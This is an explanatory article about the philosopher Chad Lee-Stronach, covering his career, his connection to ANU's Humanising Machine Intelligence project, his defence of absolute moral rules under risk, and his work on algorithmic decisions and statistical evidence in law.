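# Chad Lee-Stronach on Risk, Absolute Moral Rules and Caution in Algorithmic Decisions

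## Lee-Stronach's work and its connection to the ANU project on AI

Chad Lee-Stronach is a philosopher at Northeastern University in Boston who works on ethics, probability and, more recently, algorithms. In most of his work, he asks how people should act when they do not know what their acts will do. For example, a court may convict on evidence that leaves some doubt, and a bank may refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Moral theories often treat such choices as if everyone knew the outcome. Lee-Stronach examines how these theories, and strict moral rules in particular, apply when the person choosing knows only the probabilities.

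Lee-Stronach's early papers are on general moral theory, and algorithms became a main subject of the published work only in 2022. People usually link Lee-Stronach with AI research at the Australian National University (ANU) because of Seth Lazar, the philosopher who supervised Lee-Stronach's doctorate there and then led a large university project called Humanising Machine Intelligence. The public record shows close ties to Lazar but no post in the project.

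### Risk, expected value and absolute rules

A *decision under risk* is a choice whose possible outcomes have probabilities but are not certain, such as whether to prescribe a drug that causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in a thousand. The standard way to compare risky options is by *expected value*, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a rescue team can go to one site and save two people for certain, or go to another with a 30% chance of saving ten and a 70% chance of saving nobody. The expected values are two lives and three lives (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0), so a team that maximizes expected value goes to the second site, although it will probably save no one there.

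*Moral absolutism* is the view that some acts or trade-offs are ruled out whatever lesser good they would bring. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) opens with a choice between saving one life and sparing any number of people a mild headache. The absolutist saves the life, however large the number. This is hard to reconcile with simple expected-value reasoning, which measures every good on one scale. If a life is worth a million headaches, then a million and one headaches outweigh it. The absolutist's answer is clear enough when the rescue is certain to succeed, but much less clear when the rescue may fail, and several critics have concluded that absolutism should be rejected.

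A *risk score* is an algorithm's estimate of how likely a person is to do something. In *Liberalism and Automated Injustice* (2024), Lee-Stronach mentions bail hearings, where a judge's decision to release a defendant may depend partly on commercial software that predicts "recidivism risk", the chance that the defendant will offend again.

### Career and papers

Lee-Stronach came to philosophy from law and economics. In *Chad Lee-Stronach*, a profile on ANU's website, he recalls that he had no chance to study risky decision-making in depth in either subject. "Ethics and risk" had become a major research interest of the ANU School of Philosophy, and he joined its project on the topic to extend ethical theory using tools from economics.

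The result was a doctoral dissertation, *Morality Under Risk* (2018), with Lazar as chair of the committee and Alan Hájek, a philosopher of probability, as another supervisor. The dissertation defends absolutism using formal decision theory, the same framework its critics use. According to the abstract, almost all absolutist theories can give "systematic and plausible verdicts" in risky cases. This is partly because a moral theory does not determine which formal model represents it, so a bad result in one model need not count against the theory.

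Lee-Stronach's career later moved towards technology. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists a postdoctoral post in the ANU School of Philosophy from January to August 2019, then a one-year fellowship shared between Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society and Apple University, Apple's internal training arm. ANU's profile describes his Stanford work as a study of the ethics of statistical and automated decision-making. He has been an assistant professor at Northeastern since August 2020. He spent 2023–24 at Harvard on a fellowship held jointly at an ethics center and a center for research on computation and society, and returned to ANU as a visiting fellow in the second half of 2025.

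The published work is compact: six articles and a book chapter.

| Date | Work | Where it appeared | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | "Moral Priorities Under Risk" | *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* | Ranking some moral considerations above any amount of others |
| March 2019 | "Axiological Absolutism and Risk", with Seth Lazar | *Noûs* | Lives, headaches and uncertain rescues |
| January 2020 | "The Problem of Ignorance" | *Ethics* | When a person ought to find out more before acting |
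| April 2021 | "Morality, Uncertainty" | *Philosophical Quarterly* | Moral prohibitions when a violation is only probable |
| January 2022 | "Proceed with Caution", with Annette Zimmermann | *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* | Deference to algorithms in an unjust society |
| May 2024 | "Liberalism and Automated Injustice" | *Research Handbook on Liberalism* | Where injustice can arise in an automated system |
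| December 2024 | "Just Probabilities" | *Noûs* | Statistical evidence and legal proof |

Lee-Stronach has no known publications from 2026. Recent talks have been about privacy, authority and utilitarianism. In April 2024, Lee-Stronach gave the US Digital Service, a technology unit in the White House, a talk called "What (If Anything) Is Algorithmic Justice?"

### The Humanising Machine Intelligence project

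Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) began as a bid to ANU's Grand Challenges scheme, which funds teams from several disciplines to work on one large problem. Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a post on a Canberra blog, describes the pitch night in September 2018, when four teams competed for a single award. The project's origin as a bid probably explains why sources disagree about when it started. HMI's *All Updates*, on the project's website, dates its formation to 2019, while Safe and Responsible AI's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), a notice for a talk at the University of Texas, gives 2018. The project launched publicly on August 9, 2019.

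In its launch announcement, ANU promised the project more than $1.5 million a year for at least three years. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the total grant as 5.5 million Australian dollars. Lazar, the founding leader, stepped down in 2021 to take up a research fellowship. By 2023 the computer scientist Lexing Xie was director, and the group had grown to more than 40 academics and doctoral students in philosophy, computing, law and the social sciences.

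The project's stated aim was to design AI that represents "Australian values". Lazar said this did not presuppose one agreed set of values, since Australians disagree about morality, and that the values in a machine should have democratic backing, as laws do. The project's research included work on personalized advertising and news feeds, how people behave around automated systems, and the power that companies and governments gain from data. A strand called Algorithmic Ethics studied the moral theory a machine would need to act without human control, using care robots and self-driving vehicles as test cases.

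That last strand is the closest to Lee-Stronach's early work. Lazar called AI "a decision technology" with a picture of the world and a set of goals. Decision theory describes any agent in much the same way, using probabilities for its picture of the world and values for its goals. In his dissertation, Lee-Stronach had asked whether strict moral rules fit into that description at all.

### What ties Lee-Stronach to the project

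Lee-Stronach's main connection to HMI is through Lazar, who led the project, chaired Lee-Stronach's doctoral committee and co-wrote the 2019 paper on absolutism. Lee-Stronach was still a postdoctoral fellow in the School of Philosophy, which Lazar headed, when the project launched there in August 2019. Lee-Stronach left for Stanford the next month.

Nothing public shows a closer connection than that. Lee-Stronach's November 2025 CV lists no post in HMI, and Lazar's CV names nine other members of the founding team, but not Lee-Stronach. HMI's news of its researchers' teaching and talks in 2020 and 2021 doesn't mention Lee-Stronach either. *Designing moral machine intelligence*, from Lazar's later research group, MINT Lab, lists the speakers for an August 2019 workshop, and Lee-Stronach is not among them. Informal involvement is possible, since these people worked in the same department, but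 it would be wrong to call Lee-Stronach a member.

Lee-Stronach joined a separate project, Ethics and Risk, which Lazar led on a grant of 335,000 Australian dollars awarded in 2016 by the Australian Research Council, the national research funder. Its other investigators included Hájek and Philip Pettit, who both sat on Lee-Stronach's doctoral committee, and Katie Steele, who later joined the HMI team. The two projects shared people and some interests but had different budgets.

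The other documented tie is a special issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* on the political philosophy of data and AI, published in January 2022 and guest-edited by Annette Zimmermann, Kate Vredenburgh and Lazar. "Proceed with Caution", which Zimmermann wrote with Lee-Stronach, is the first article after the introduction. Here too the link to HMI is through Lazar. The funding statement credits Lazar's editorial work to two Australian Research Council grants and does not mention HMI. The grant numbers fit Ethics and Risk and Lazar's later fellowship.

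Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar (2022) observe in their introduction, *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI*, that lawyers and computer scientists had written a great deal about the politics of AI, while political philosophers had written fairly little. They divide the eight papers into two groups. The first group, on fair decisions, includes Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's paper, one by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on arbitrary algorithms, and one by Sina Fazelpour, Zachary Lipton and David Danks, who object to measuring fairness on a fixed set of data as though society did not change. In the fourth paper, Renée Jorgensen asks when a court may judge a defendant by the record of similar people. Lee-Stronach had commented on related work by Jorgensen at Princeton in 2019.

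The second group is about power. Vredenburgh argues that workers lose a kind of freedom when they cannot understand the systems that manage them, and Thomas Christiano argues that AI-driven persuasion threatens political equality. Lichelle Wolmarans and Alex Voorhoeve ask what could justify social networks' use of personal data if consent cannot. Claire Benn and Lazar argue that the main harm of targeted influence is its effect on whole populations rather than wrongs to particular users.

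### Why automated decisions raise these questions

An automated system that sorts people usually has to act on probabilities. A lender's software, for example, estimates each applicant's risk of default, and the lender then needs a *threshold rule*, which permits or requires an act depending on whether a probability is above or below a fixed level. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose chance of default is 20% or more. If the estimates are accurate, four in five of those refused at exactly 20% would have repaid. Whoever sets the level decides how many such mistaken refusals are acceptable to avoid one bad loan, which is a moral judgment as well as a commercial one.

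Lee-Stronach's 2024 chapter gives an example in which the designers got this judgment badly wrong. A welfare department automates its debt notices to recover as much money as possible from people it considers overpaid. The system can fail to notify someone who was overpaid (a false negative) or send a notice to someone who owes nothing (a false positive). The department's goal gives no weight to false positives, and Lee-Stronach locates the injustice in this way of defining the problem.

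An expected value calculation shows the fault. Let *p* be the probability that a person owes money, *B* the benefit of recovering a real debt and *H* the harm of a false demand. Sending the notice has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If a false demand is four times as bad as a missed debt, the department should be more than 80% sure before it sends a notice. If *H* is zero, any chance of a debt is enough to justify sending one.

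Lee-Stronach cites a real counterpart to this example, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme. In the chapter's version, a simple formula compares a person's average monthly income with the limit for benefits. Someone who earns $24,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six averages $2,000 a month, so with a limit of $1,500 the formula shows an overpayment even for the months without income. The formula involves no machine learning. Lee-Stronach is wary of the label "automated injustice" because it groups such arithmetic with social media feeds and predictive policing, which go wrong in different ways and need different remedies.

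The chapter sorts these faults using a scheme from David Marr, a vision scientist. Marr distinguished between the problem a system has to solve, the data and procedure it uses, and the physical machinery it runs on. A face-recognition program that fails on dark-skinned women because its training pictures show mostly white men has a fault in its data. The welfare system's fault is in the problem itself, so more accurate income records would not make its goal just. Lee-Stronach also raises, but does not settle, a more basic doubt about whether institutions, especially in law, should treat judgments about individuals as prediction problems at all.

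The other difficulty is scale. Different human officials decide differently, but software applies one rule to everyone. When many employers or lenders rely on similar software, a person rejected by one may be rejected by the others too. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary algorithms wrong people by excluding them in this way.

Small risks also add up at scale. If each notice independently has a 1% chance of being false, an official who sends one will very probably wrong nobody, but a department that sends a thousand has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making no mistake. For someone who only weighs costs and benefits, this is the same risk multiplied by a thousand. It is harder for an absolutist who believes that the state must never take money from a person who does not owe it, because the department can be almost certain, before it sends the first notice, that its rule for sending notices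 will lead it to do so.

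## Absolute moral rules when harm is only probable

A rule such as "never harm a patient" gives clear guidance when a doctor knows what a drug will do. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) argued that absolutist theories cannot give acceptable guidance when it is uncertain whether an act breaks a rule, as when the doctor knows only the probabilities. Lee-Stronach calls this objection the *Problem of Risk*, and much of his early work is a reply to it. He agrees with the critics about one kind of absolutism and defends another.

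### Three rules that fail

Lee-Stronach illustrates the problem with a doctor who must give a patient either Drug A or Drug B. One will cure her and the other will harm her, but the doctor is unsure which. The doctor cannot choose between them using only the rule "Never harm a patient". The absolutist must add a rule about probabilities, and Smith and Jackson considered three such rules.

A *zero-risk rule* forbids any act that has some chance of causing harm. Almost every act has some chance of breaking almost any moral rule, so this forbids nearly everything. For example, Huemer (2010) notes in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that whatever you do today might break a promise you made long ago and forgot. A *certainty rule* forbids only acts that are certain to cause harm, which permits nearly everything because hardly anything is certain.

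The remaining candidate is a threshold rule, which here limits the probability of harm. Such a rule contradicts itself over repeated acts. Suppose the limit is 15%, and the doctor has two patients, each with an independent 10% chance of harm from the treatment. The rule permits each treatment on its own but forbids giving both, because together they carry a 19% chance of harming at least one patient (1 − 0.9²).

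Huemer applies the same reasoning to criminal courts. Suppose courts must never knowingly punish the innocent, and they convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted limit. Over millions of trials, they will still almost certainly punish an innocent person. A limit on the total risk would therefore rule out almost any criminal justice system. A limit on each juror's total risk would be no better, because a juror who had already convicted one doubtful defendant would need stronger evidence against the next.

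### Two attempts to save the threshold

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson in 2008 that we owe our duties to individuals. On their view, the doctor must keep each patient's risk below the limit, and the two patients together are not another person with rights. Lee-Stronach objects that the contradiction returns with a single patient who needs three drugs. If each has a 10% chance of harming her, the whole course has a 27% chance, so a limit of 25% permits each drug but forbids the course. The absolutist could decide that giving the three drugs is one act, or three, but would then need a similar ruling for the next puzzle, which Lee-Stronach compares to playing Whack-A-Mole.

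Huemer raises a more disturbing objection to limits on individual risk. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways. He can shoot a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in the cities faces a risk above 10%, so the rule forbids the shooting and permits the bombing.

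Patrick Hawley, also writing in 2008, proposed discarding every option over the limit, then choosing the best of the rest. With two patients, the doctor would discard the option of treating both and treat one. Lee-Stronach replies that the doctor may not have the option of treating fewer patients. In his example, thirty patients all need treatment, and the limit forbids only acts that are more than 95% likely to harm someone. Each patient has a 0.9 chance of responding well to Drug A and a 0.1 chance with Drug B. The probability that all thirty respond well to Drug A is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, so the chance of harming at least one is about 0.96.

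Hawley's rule therefore excludes giving Drug A to everyone. Giving everyone Drug B is far more dangerous, and giving it to only some patients breaks another rule in the example, against using a drug that is more likely than the alternative to harm the patient. No option remains, although Drug A is the best choice for each of the thirty patients. A stricter limit makes the problem worse, because at 50%, giving Drug A to just seven patients would exceed it.

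### Option absolutism and relational absolutism

Lee-Stronach argues that both replies change what the theory treats as morally important but leave its structure the same. Under *option absolutism*, whether an act is prohibited depends on the act alone, as when a hospital bans a drug regardless of what other drugs are available. Under *relational absolutism*, it depends partly on how the act compares with the alternatives, as when a hospital bans any drug for which it has a safer substitute.

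The dissertation proves that option absolutism cannot meet three modest demands. It must give a verdict on every act. It must forbid some acts that are merely risky. And it must respect *dominance*, which means that if one option is never worse than another and is sometimes better, you should choose it. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the theory bans Drug C as too dangerous, although the drug has some chance of curing the patient.
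2. Because the ban depends on Drug C alone, it holds whatever the alternatives are.
3. Now suppose the only alternative is Drug D, which is certain to kill her. Drug C is never worse than Drug D and may save her, so dominance requires Drug C.
4. The theory must therefore either lift a ban that was supposed to be unconditional or reject dominance.

An option absolutist could say that the doctor faces a tragic dilemma in which giving either drug is wrong. Lee-Stronach finds this implausible because real dilemmas involve conflicts between different values. Here the only value at stake is the patient's welfare, which favors Drug C. The absolutist could also say that the doctor can always do nothing, but Lee-Stronach worries that a theory relying on this reply would require inaction whenever action carried a risk.

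Lee-Stronach needs only one suitable rule to show that relational absolutism can meet the demands. His rule prohibits an act when an available alternative has a higher expected value, where value measures how well an outcome respects moral rules. This forbids some risky acts and permits others. It can't conflict with dominance, because an option that is never better and sometimes worse cannot have the higher expected value. In the case of the thirty patients, giving everyone Drug A harms three people on average and giving everyone Drug B harms 27, so the doctor gives Drug A.

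This may no longer be absolutism. Smith and Jackson had excluded relational rules from their definition because even utilitarianism "absolutely" forbids failing to do the most good. Lee-Stronach's 2021 article on the same problem, *Morality, Uncertainty*, shows that this worry is justified. Suppose that torturing an innocent child counts as −1,000,000 and making another person happy counts as +1, whatever else the act involves. Then making a million and one people happy justifies the torture. If values add up like this, maximizing expected value solves the Problem of Risk only by giving up the absolute rule.

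In the article, Lee-Stronach therefore defends a narrower view, *property absolutism*, on which an act's wrongful features can prohibit it regardless of the good it does. This view requires that values do not simply add up. He argues that good results lose some or all of their moral value when they come from wrongdoing, so the happiness produced by torture counts for little or nothing. He finds the idea in Kant, who held that a good will is the condition of every other good, including happiness. The argument is convincing in the case of the child, but less clear when the wrong is only probable. In the dissertation, Lee-Stronach asks how to weigh a good that wrongdoing may or may not have cancelled, and leaves the question open.

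The article also states the repetition problem as a proof. If an option absolutist theory permits some risks, enough of them will add up to a risk that it forbids. The theory then permits each act but forbids the plan made up of them. The proof assumes that a plan has no moral features beyond those of its parts, which an absolutist could deny.

### Kant, Anscombe, Nozick and Russian roulette

Lee-Stronach argues that the philosophers whom critics usually cite as absolutists were not option absolutists. An option absolutist must accept that all of a person's options may be prohibited, and must ignore how those options compare. Kant appears to do neither. He thought real duties never conflict, and that when the grounds for two duties clash, the stronger ground prevails. This view is good evidence that Kant compared moral reasons, but it doesn't show that he would have let anything outweigh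 the reason against lying.

Lee-Stronach's case is weaker for Elizabeth Anscombe. She called President Truman's decision to bomb Nagasaki murderous partly because it disregarded Japan's wish to negotiate, which Lee-Stronach takes as a comparison with a better option. But she also wrote that a careful attack on military targets is not murder even if some innocent people are certain to die. This view fits at least as well with the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes the harm people intend from the harm they merely foresee. Double effect does not remove the Problem of Risk either, because, as Huemer points out, someone who intends to harm a particular person may be unsure whether that person is innocent.

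Robert Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could account for risk. If even stealing a pin violates someone's rights, he saw no principled way to decide how small a risk of violating them must be to be acceptable. Lee-Stronach proposes that every risk counts, with smaller risks counting less, and that people should maximize their expected respect for rights. This revises Nozick's theory more than it interprets it, since Nozick opposed turning rights into goals. Lee-Stronach mentions this objection in a footnote and replies that following the rule need not involve treating anyone as a mere means.

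Russian roulette is a harder test. Suppose you must play it on an unwilling victim, and you can choose only whether to load five or six bullets into a six-chamber revolver. Relational absolutism permits five, which sounds monstrous. Lee-Stronach answers that the act is still wrongful, and a reason for shame, compensation or even punishment. It is permissible only in the sense that you had nothing less wrong to do. That is a sensible answer about which option to choose, but "never permissible" now means "never permissible if you can do something less wrong", and some absolutists will think this gives up what made the rule absolute.

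### A life against any number of headaches

*Lexical priority* ranks one kind of moral consideration above any amount of another, such as lives above headaches. Huemer argues that such views face the same three bad choices. If any chance of saving a life outranks every headache, a donor must fund even the most hopeless rescue before curing a billion headaches. If only a certain rescue outranks them, the priority never applies. If a rescue outranks them once its probability passes a threshold, the contradictions return. Huemer proposes dropping lexical priority and giving every consideration a finite weight, multiplied by its probability.

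"Moral Priorities Under Risk", which is very close to the dissertation's second chapter, keeps the priority. In its example, an official is deciding whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving vehicles. Passengers would enjoy the ride more, but pedestrians might misjudge the speed and die, and the official believes that no amount of enjoyment can justify a death. Critics often represent this belief by giving a death infinite negative value. Every option with any risk of death then has an expected value of minus infinity, so the official can't use expected value to rank a small risk above a large one.

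Lee-Stronach instead gives each option two finite scores, one for safety and one for enjoyment. The official chooses the option with the better expected safety score and looks at enjoyment only to break a tie. The dissertation works through two sets of evidence:

| Evidence | Option | Chance that pedestrians are careless | Safety score if they are | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance either way | Raise limit | 5% | −1,000 | −50 |
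| Same chance either way | Keep limit | 5% | −2 | −0.1 |
| Higher speed makes people careful | Raise limit | 0.1% | −1,000 | −1 |
| Higher speed makes people careful | Keep limit | 45% | −2 | −0.9 |

The official keeps the limit in both cases. Critics would object to the second verdict, because a 0.1% chance of disaster rules out raising the limit however many passengers would benefit. Lee-Stronach responds that people should ignore sufficiently remote possibilities. The cutoff should be whatever level best serves safety when officials follow it as a rule, given their limited time, information and ability to weigh evidence. If the cutoff is odds of 1 to 99, or 1%, the official ignores the 0.1% chance. Raising the limit then scores zero on safety, so the official raises it for the passengers' benefit.

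This result is awkward because, on the original figures, raising the limit was slightly worse for safety, the value that is supposed to come first. In a master's thesis, *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) finds the same kind of fault in cutoffs generally. A clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000 will see no difference between a vaccine with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 in a million chance, though the second is a hundred times deadlier.

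The verdict a cutoff gives also depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. In another of Barrington's examples, a missile test has a 0.4% chance of killing civilians, and the cutoff is 0.3%. If the missile can hit only one building, the commander must count the risk. If it is equally likely to hit either of two buildings, each possibility has a 0.2% chance, and the commander ignores both. Lee-Stronach accepts that a theory has to say which possibilities matter, such as whether an official should consider the risk to particular people or the chance that anyone at all will die. That answers some versions of the problem, but two nearly identical tests can still get opposite verdicts.

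### Capping the value of small goods

Lazar and Lee-Stronach offered a different answer, which keeps ordinary expected value and needs no cutoff. They put a ceiling on the total value of minor goods. Each extra headache cured adds a little less than the one before, so the total approaches the ceiling without reaching it.

In the dissertation's version, saving a life is worth 10 units, and the value of curing headaches has a ceiling of 10, however many are cured. A donor has $1,000 to give to one of two charities. One has a 1% chance of saving a life, for an expected value of 0.1. The other will certainly cure enough headaches to be worth about 5, so the donor cures the headaches. If the rescue were certain, the donor would save the life instead, no matter how many headaches the other charity could cure.

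Whether headaches can outweigh a chance of saving a life depends on how high the ceiling is. If it equals the value of a life, enough headaches can outweigh any rescue that is less than certain, which is close to the certainty rule. If it is only 1 unit, no number of headaches can outweigh a 10% chance of saving a life.

The approach also needs a way to decide whether to judge single acts or whole sequences. Suppose the donor receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count toward the total, curing more adds only about 0.001 units, and the donor should try to save the life. If the count starts again, the second gift is worth 5 units, like the first. Over 500 such gifts, a donor who judges each one separately cures headaches every time. A donor who judges them together would give to the life-saving charity, because 500 gifts would save five lives on average, worth 50 units, while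 the total value of curing headaches can never reach 10.

Acts can't all be counted separately, because each installment of a payment would then start a new count, and paying in installments would do more good than paying the same sum at once. They can't all be counted together either, because the value of curing a headache today might then depend on every headache anyone has ever cured. Lee-Stronach suggests, as a sketch, that acts belong together when they decide between the competing claims of the same people. A donor who repeatedly passes over the same person at risk of malaria neglects that person more each time, but the count restarts when someone else is at risk.

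Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, agree that a ceiling looks more promising than infinite value, but argue that it creates many other problems. Barrington adapts one of their cases. Suppose that not killing outranks saving lives, and saving lives outranks money, so that the value of saving lives also has a ceiling. The head of a charity will save five million people by getting to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs a dollar more to drive. Because the value of the lives saved is already near the ceiling, saving one more is worth less than the dollar.

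Barrington instead proposes discarding any option whose expected violation of duty is too great, then maximizing expected value among the rest. This avoids the ceiling, but a fixed filter still needs further rules for cases where every option fails it and for long series of acts that each pass it.

### Repeated decisions by an automated system

Lee-Stronach uses self-driving vehicles only as the setting for an example and does not apply these results to automated decisions about people. The same arithmetic applies to such decisions, though, because small risks add up, as they did with the welfare department's debt notices. Suppose a benefits agency's software has a 0.1% chance of wrongfully harming someone in each decision. Over 5,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one such harm is about 99%, and the expected number of harms is five.

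A threshold rule with a limit of 1% permits any one of these decisions. If the agency applies the limit to the running total of risk, it must stop at the eleventh applicant, even though that case is no riskier than the tenth. If it applies the limit to each applicant separately, it can continue no matter how many people are harmed.

A relational rule would have the agency compare the software with its alternatives. If caseworkers would wrongfully harm 15 people in the same 5,000 cases, the software is better. If an extra check would cut the number to two, the agency should add the check, and under lexical priority it must do so however much time and money this takes. The agency could hardly dismiss one chance in a thousand as too remote to consider. Lee-Stronach's case for ignoring small risks is based on human limitations, and he concedes that it may not hold for more capable agents. Software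 can track such risks with almost no computation.

If the total value of minor goods is capped, the verdict depends on what the agency counts as one act. Suppose a wrongful harm counts as −10, and the time and money saved are worth 0.02 per decision but at most 10 in total. A single decision gains 0.02 against an expected harm of 0.01, so it passes. All 5,000 together gain at most 10 against an expected harm of 50, so the program fails. Lee-Stronach's sketch would tend to count each decision as a separate act, because each puts a different person at risk. But the agency chooses the software once, for everybody, which is a good reason to judge the program as a whole.

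## Statistical evidence and what a risk score leaves out

Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. If a prosecutor charges one of the hundred at random, the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. Most people think a court should not convict on this figure alone, although courts do convict on eyewitness testimony, which is often less reliable. The legal scholar Charles Nesson published a version of the example in 1979, and philosophers still disagree about it.

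The 99% figure is *statistical evidence*, evidence about an individual that comes only from frequencies in a group they belong to. A typical risk score is the same kind of evidence. A lender's software gives an applicant a 20% chance of default because about 20% of past borrowers with similar records defaulted. If a frequency is not enough to convict a prisoner, it may not be enough to refuse someone a loan. Lee-Stronach gives different reasons for doubt in separate papers on courts and lenders.

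### Where the threshold comes from

A court that convicts on probabilities needs a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives one by weighing the two possible mistakes, as in the example of the welfare department's debt notices. If *F* is the cost of convicting an innocent person and *M* the cost of acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict when the probability of guilt, *p*, is high enough that:

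*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. In a civil case, where the two mistakes may be equally bad, it is 0.5.

A randomly chosen prisoner easily meets the formula's threshold for conviction. By this formula, the court should convict all hundred, even though everyone knows that one is innocent. One false conviction counts as a loss of 9 units, while 99 false acquittals count as a loss of 99.

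Raising the threshold would not help, because with one innocent prisoner in a large enough yard, the probability of guilt would exceed any threshold short of certainty. *F* and *M* are also open to dispute. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), which defends the use of probability in legal proof, treats the choice of standard as a policy question that probability theory cannot settle. But the puzzle arises whatever threshold policymakers choose.

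### Thomson's causal account

In *Just probabilities* (2023), Lee-Stronach argues that legal standards of proof reduce to thresholds of probability. He argues that courts still may not find people liable on statistics alone, because deriving the right probability takes more than statistics. He combines the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's account of evidence with formal methods of causal inference, the mathematical tools for working out what causes what. This implies that the prisoner's 99% is not yet the probability a court should compare with its threshold.

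*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) starts with a traffic accident. A taxi weaving across the road at night forces a driver into a parked car. She could not see the taxi's color, but six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. The probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is therefore 60%, and a civil court requires only a probability above 50%. Most people are still uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Thomson suspects that they want evidence with an appropriate causal link to Red Cab's causing the accident.

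A witness who thought the cab looked red would provide such a link, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence that Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl, would also provide one, because the party would help explain the accident. The link can also run through a common cause. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on shortly afterwards, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection with the accident.

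Statistics can also have the right connection to an individual case. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial makeup of an employer's workforce is very different from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so Thomson counts these statistics as evidence about the applicant's case.

A causal link need not make a verdict more likely to be correct, so it is harder to say why the link should matter. Thomson's answer is that without it, a jury that reaches a true verdict is just lucky. Suppose Alfred knows only that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he does not know it. If he tells Bert that he knows, and Bert throws the tickets away, Bert can fairly complain even if none of them would have won. A jury that convicts on a frequency is in Alfred's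 position, and its verdict leads to punishment. Evidence with the right causal link would give the jury something like a guarantee.

On the view Thomson describes, a civil jury must think it more likely than not that the facts before it guarantee the defendant's liability, and a criminal jury must be sure of this beyond a reasonable doubt. These thresholds apply to a causal claim about this particular defendant. Lee-Stronach's thesis is close to this view in spirit.

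Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, repeats an objection to the causal account. If a guilty prisoner had stayed out of the attack, there would have been 98 attackers instead of 99, so the statistic does depend causally on what that prisoner did. Thomson partly answers this in another example, where she requires that a feature that distinguishes the defendant from the other suspects play a causal role. The count of 99 fails this test because it would be the same whichever prisoner had stayed out. It is still hard to say exactly which causal links count. *Proof Paradoxes* uses a formal model of causation to refine the test against a similar objection, and Lee-Stronach also uses formal methods.

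### Rival explanations, and a defense of bare statistics

Other philosophers explain the puzzle without requiring a causal link. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) proposed the *sensitivity* account, on which good evidence would probably have been different if the defendant had been innocent. An honest witness would probably not have identified an innocent prisoner, whereas the 99% figure counts equally against all hundred prisoners. The account fits trials better than predictions. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti point out in *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) that police reasonably send officers to large events, even though they would send them whether or not a crime was going to happen there.

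In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, Martin Smith proposes a standard based on what is normal rather than what is frequent. If a witness identifies an innocent person, something has gone wrong that needs explaining. But if a prisoner chosen at random turns out to be the innocent one, no explanation is needed, because the group was known to include one innocent prisoner.

Littlejohn gives a counterexample to Smith's standard in *Justified Belief and Just Conviction*. Courts convict a hundred prisoners in separate trials, each on strong evidence such as recordings and confessions. An informant then reveals that exactly one of them was framed, but disappears before saying which. A mistake somewhere is now certain, so it is no longer abnormal, and Smith's standard seems to require freeing all hundred. Silva (2025) makes the opposite objection in *Legal Standards of Proof*, arguing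 that merely statistical evidence can sometimes satisfy the standard.

Littlejohn prefers a knowledge standard, on which a jury should convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty. The jury can't know that a random prisoner is guilty, but it can know this of the 99 who are guilty in the frame-up case. Because nobody can know something false, every conviction of an innocent person breaches the standard, however careful the jury was. Critics find this too demanding, but Littlejohn replies that we owe reparations to people whom courts convict by mistake, which suggests that the courts violated their rights.

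All these accounts protect the defendant, but Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that they can be unjust to the victim in civil cases. Many laborers developed mesothelioma, an often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single asbestos fiber could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible, but no one could prove which. Every claim would have failed under the usual rules, but British courts eventually made exceptions. A ban on bare statistical evidence would have denied these workers any compensation.

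The argument is strong here partly because all the employers were negligent, whereas Red Cab may have done nothing wrong. Ross also limits the argument to civil law, so it doesn't support convicting the prisoner.

### From past events to future risks

A court has to decide whether the defendant did a particular thing, and a group frequency can be strong evidence about a different question. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) gives a calculation in which 74% of burglars have a prior conviction, compared with 1% of the general population. Because a prior conviction is 74 times as common among burglars, it strongly supports the claim that someone who has one has committed a burglary at some point, but it does not follow that they committed the burglary they are charged with.

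A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, not to explain a past event, so the default rate among similar borrowers seems to be the right evidence. A human loan officer would rely on generalizations too. Chiao makes this point about bail, where a judge who considers a defendant's job history and drug use is also reasoning from what such people tend to do. The main difference is that someone has tested the algorithm's generalizations against data. Chiao concludes that doubts about statistical evidence do not justify a general objection to algorithms in court.

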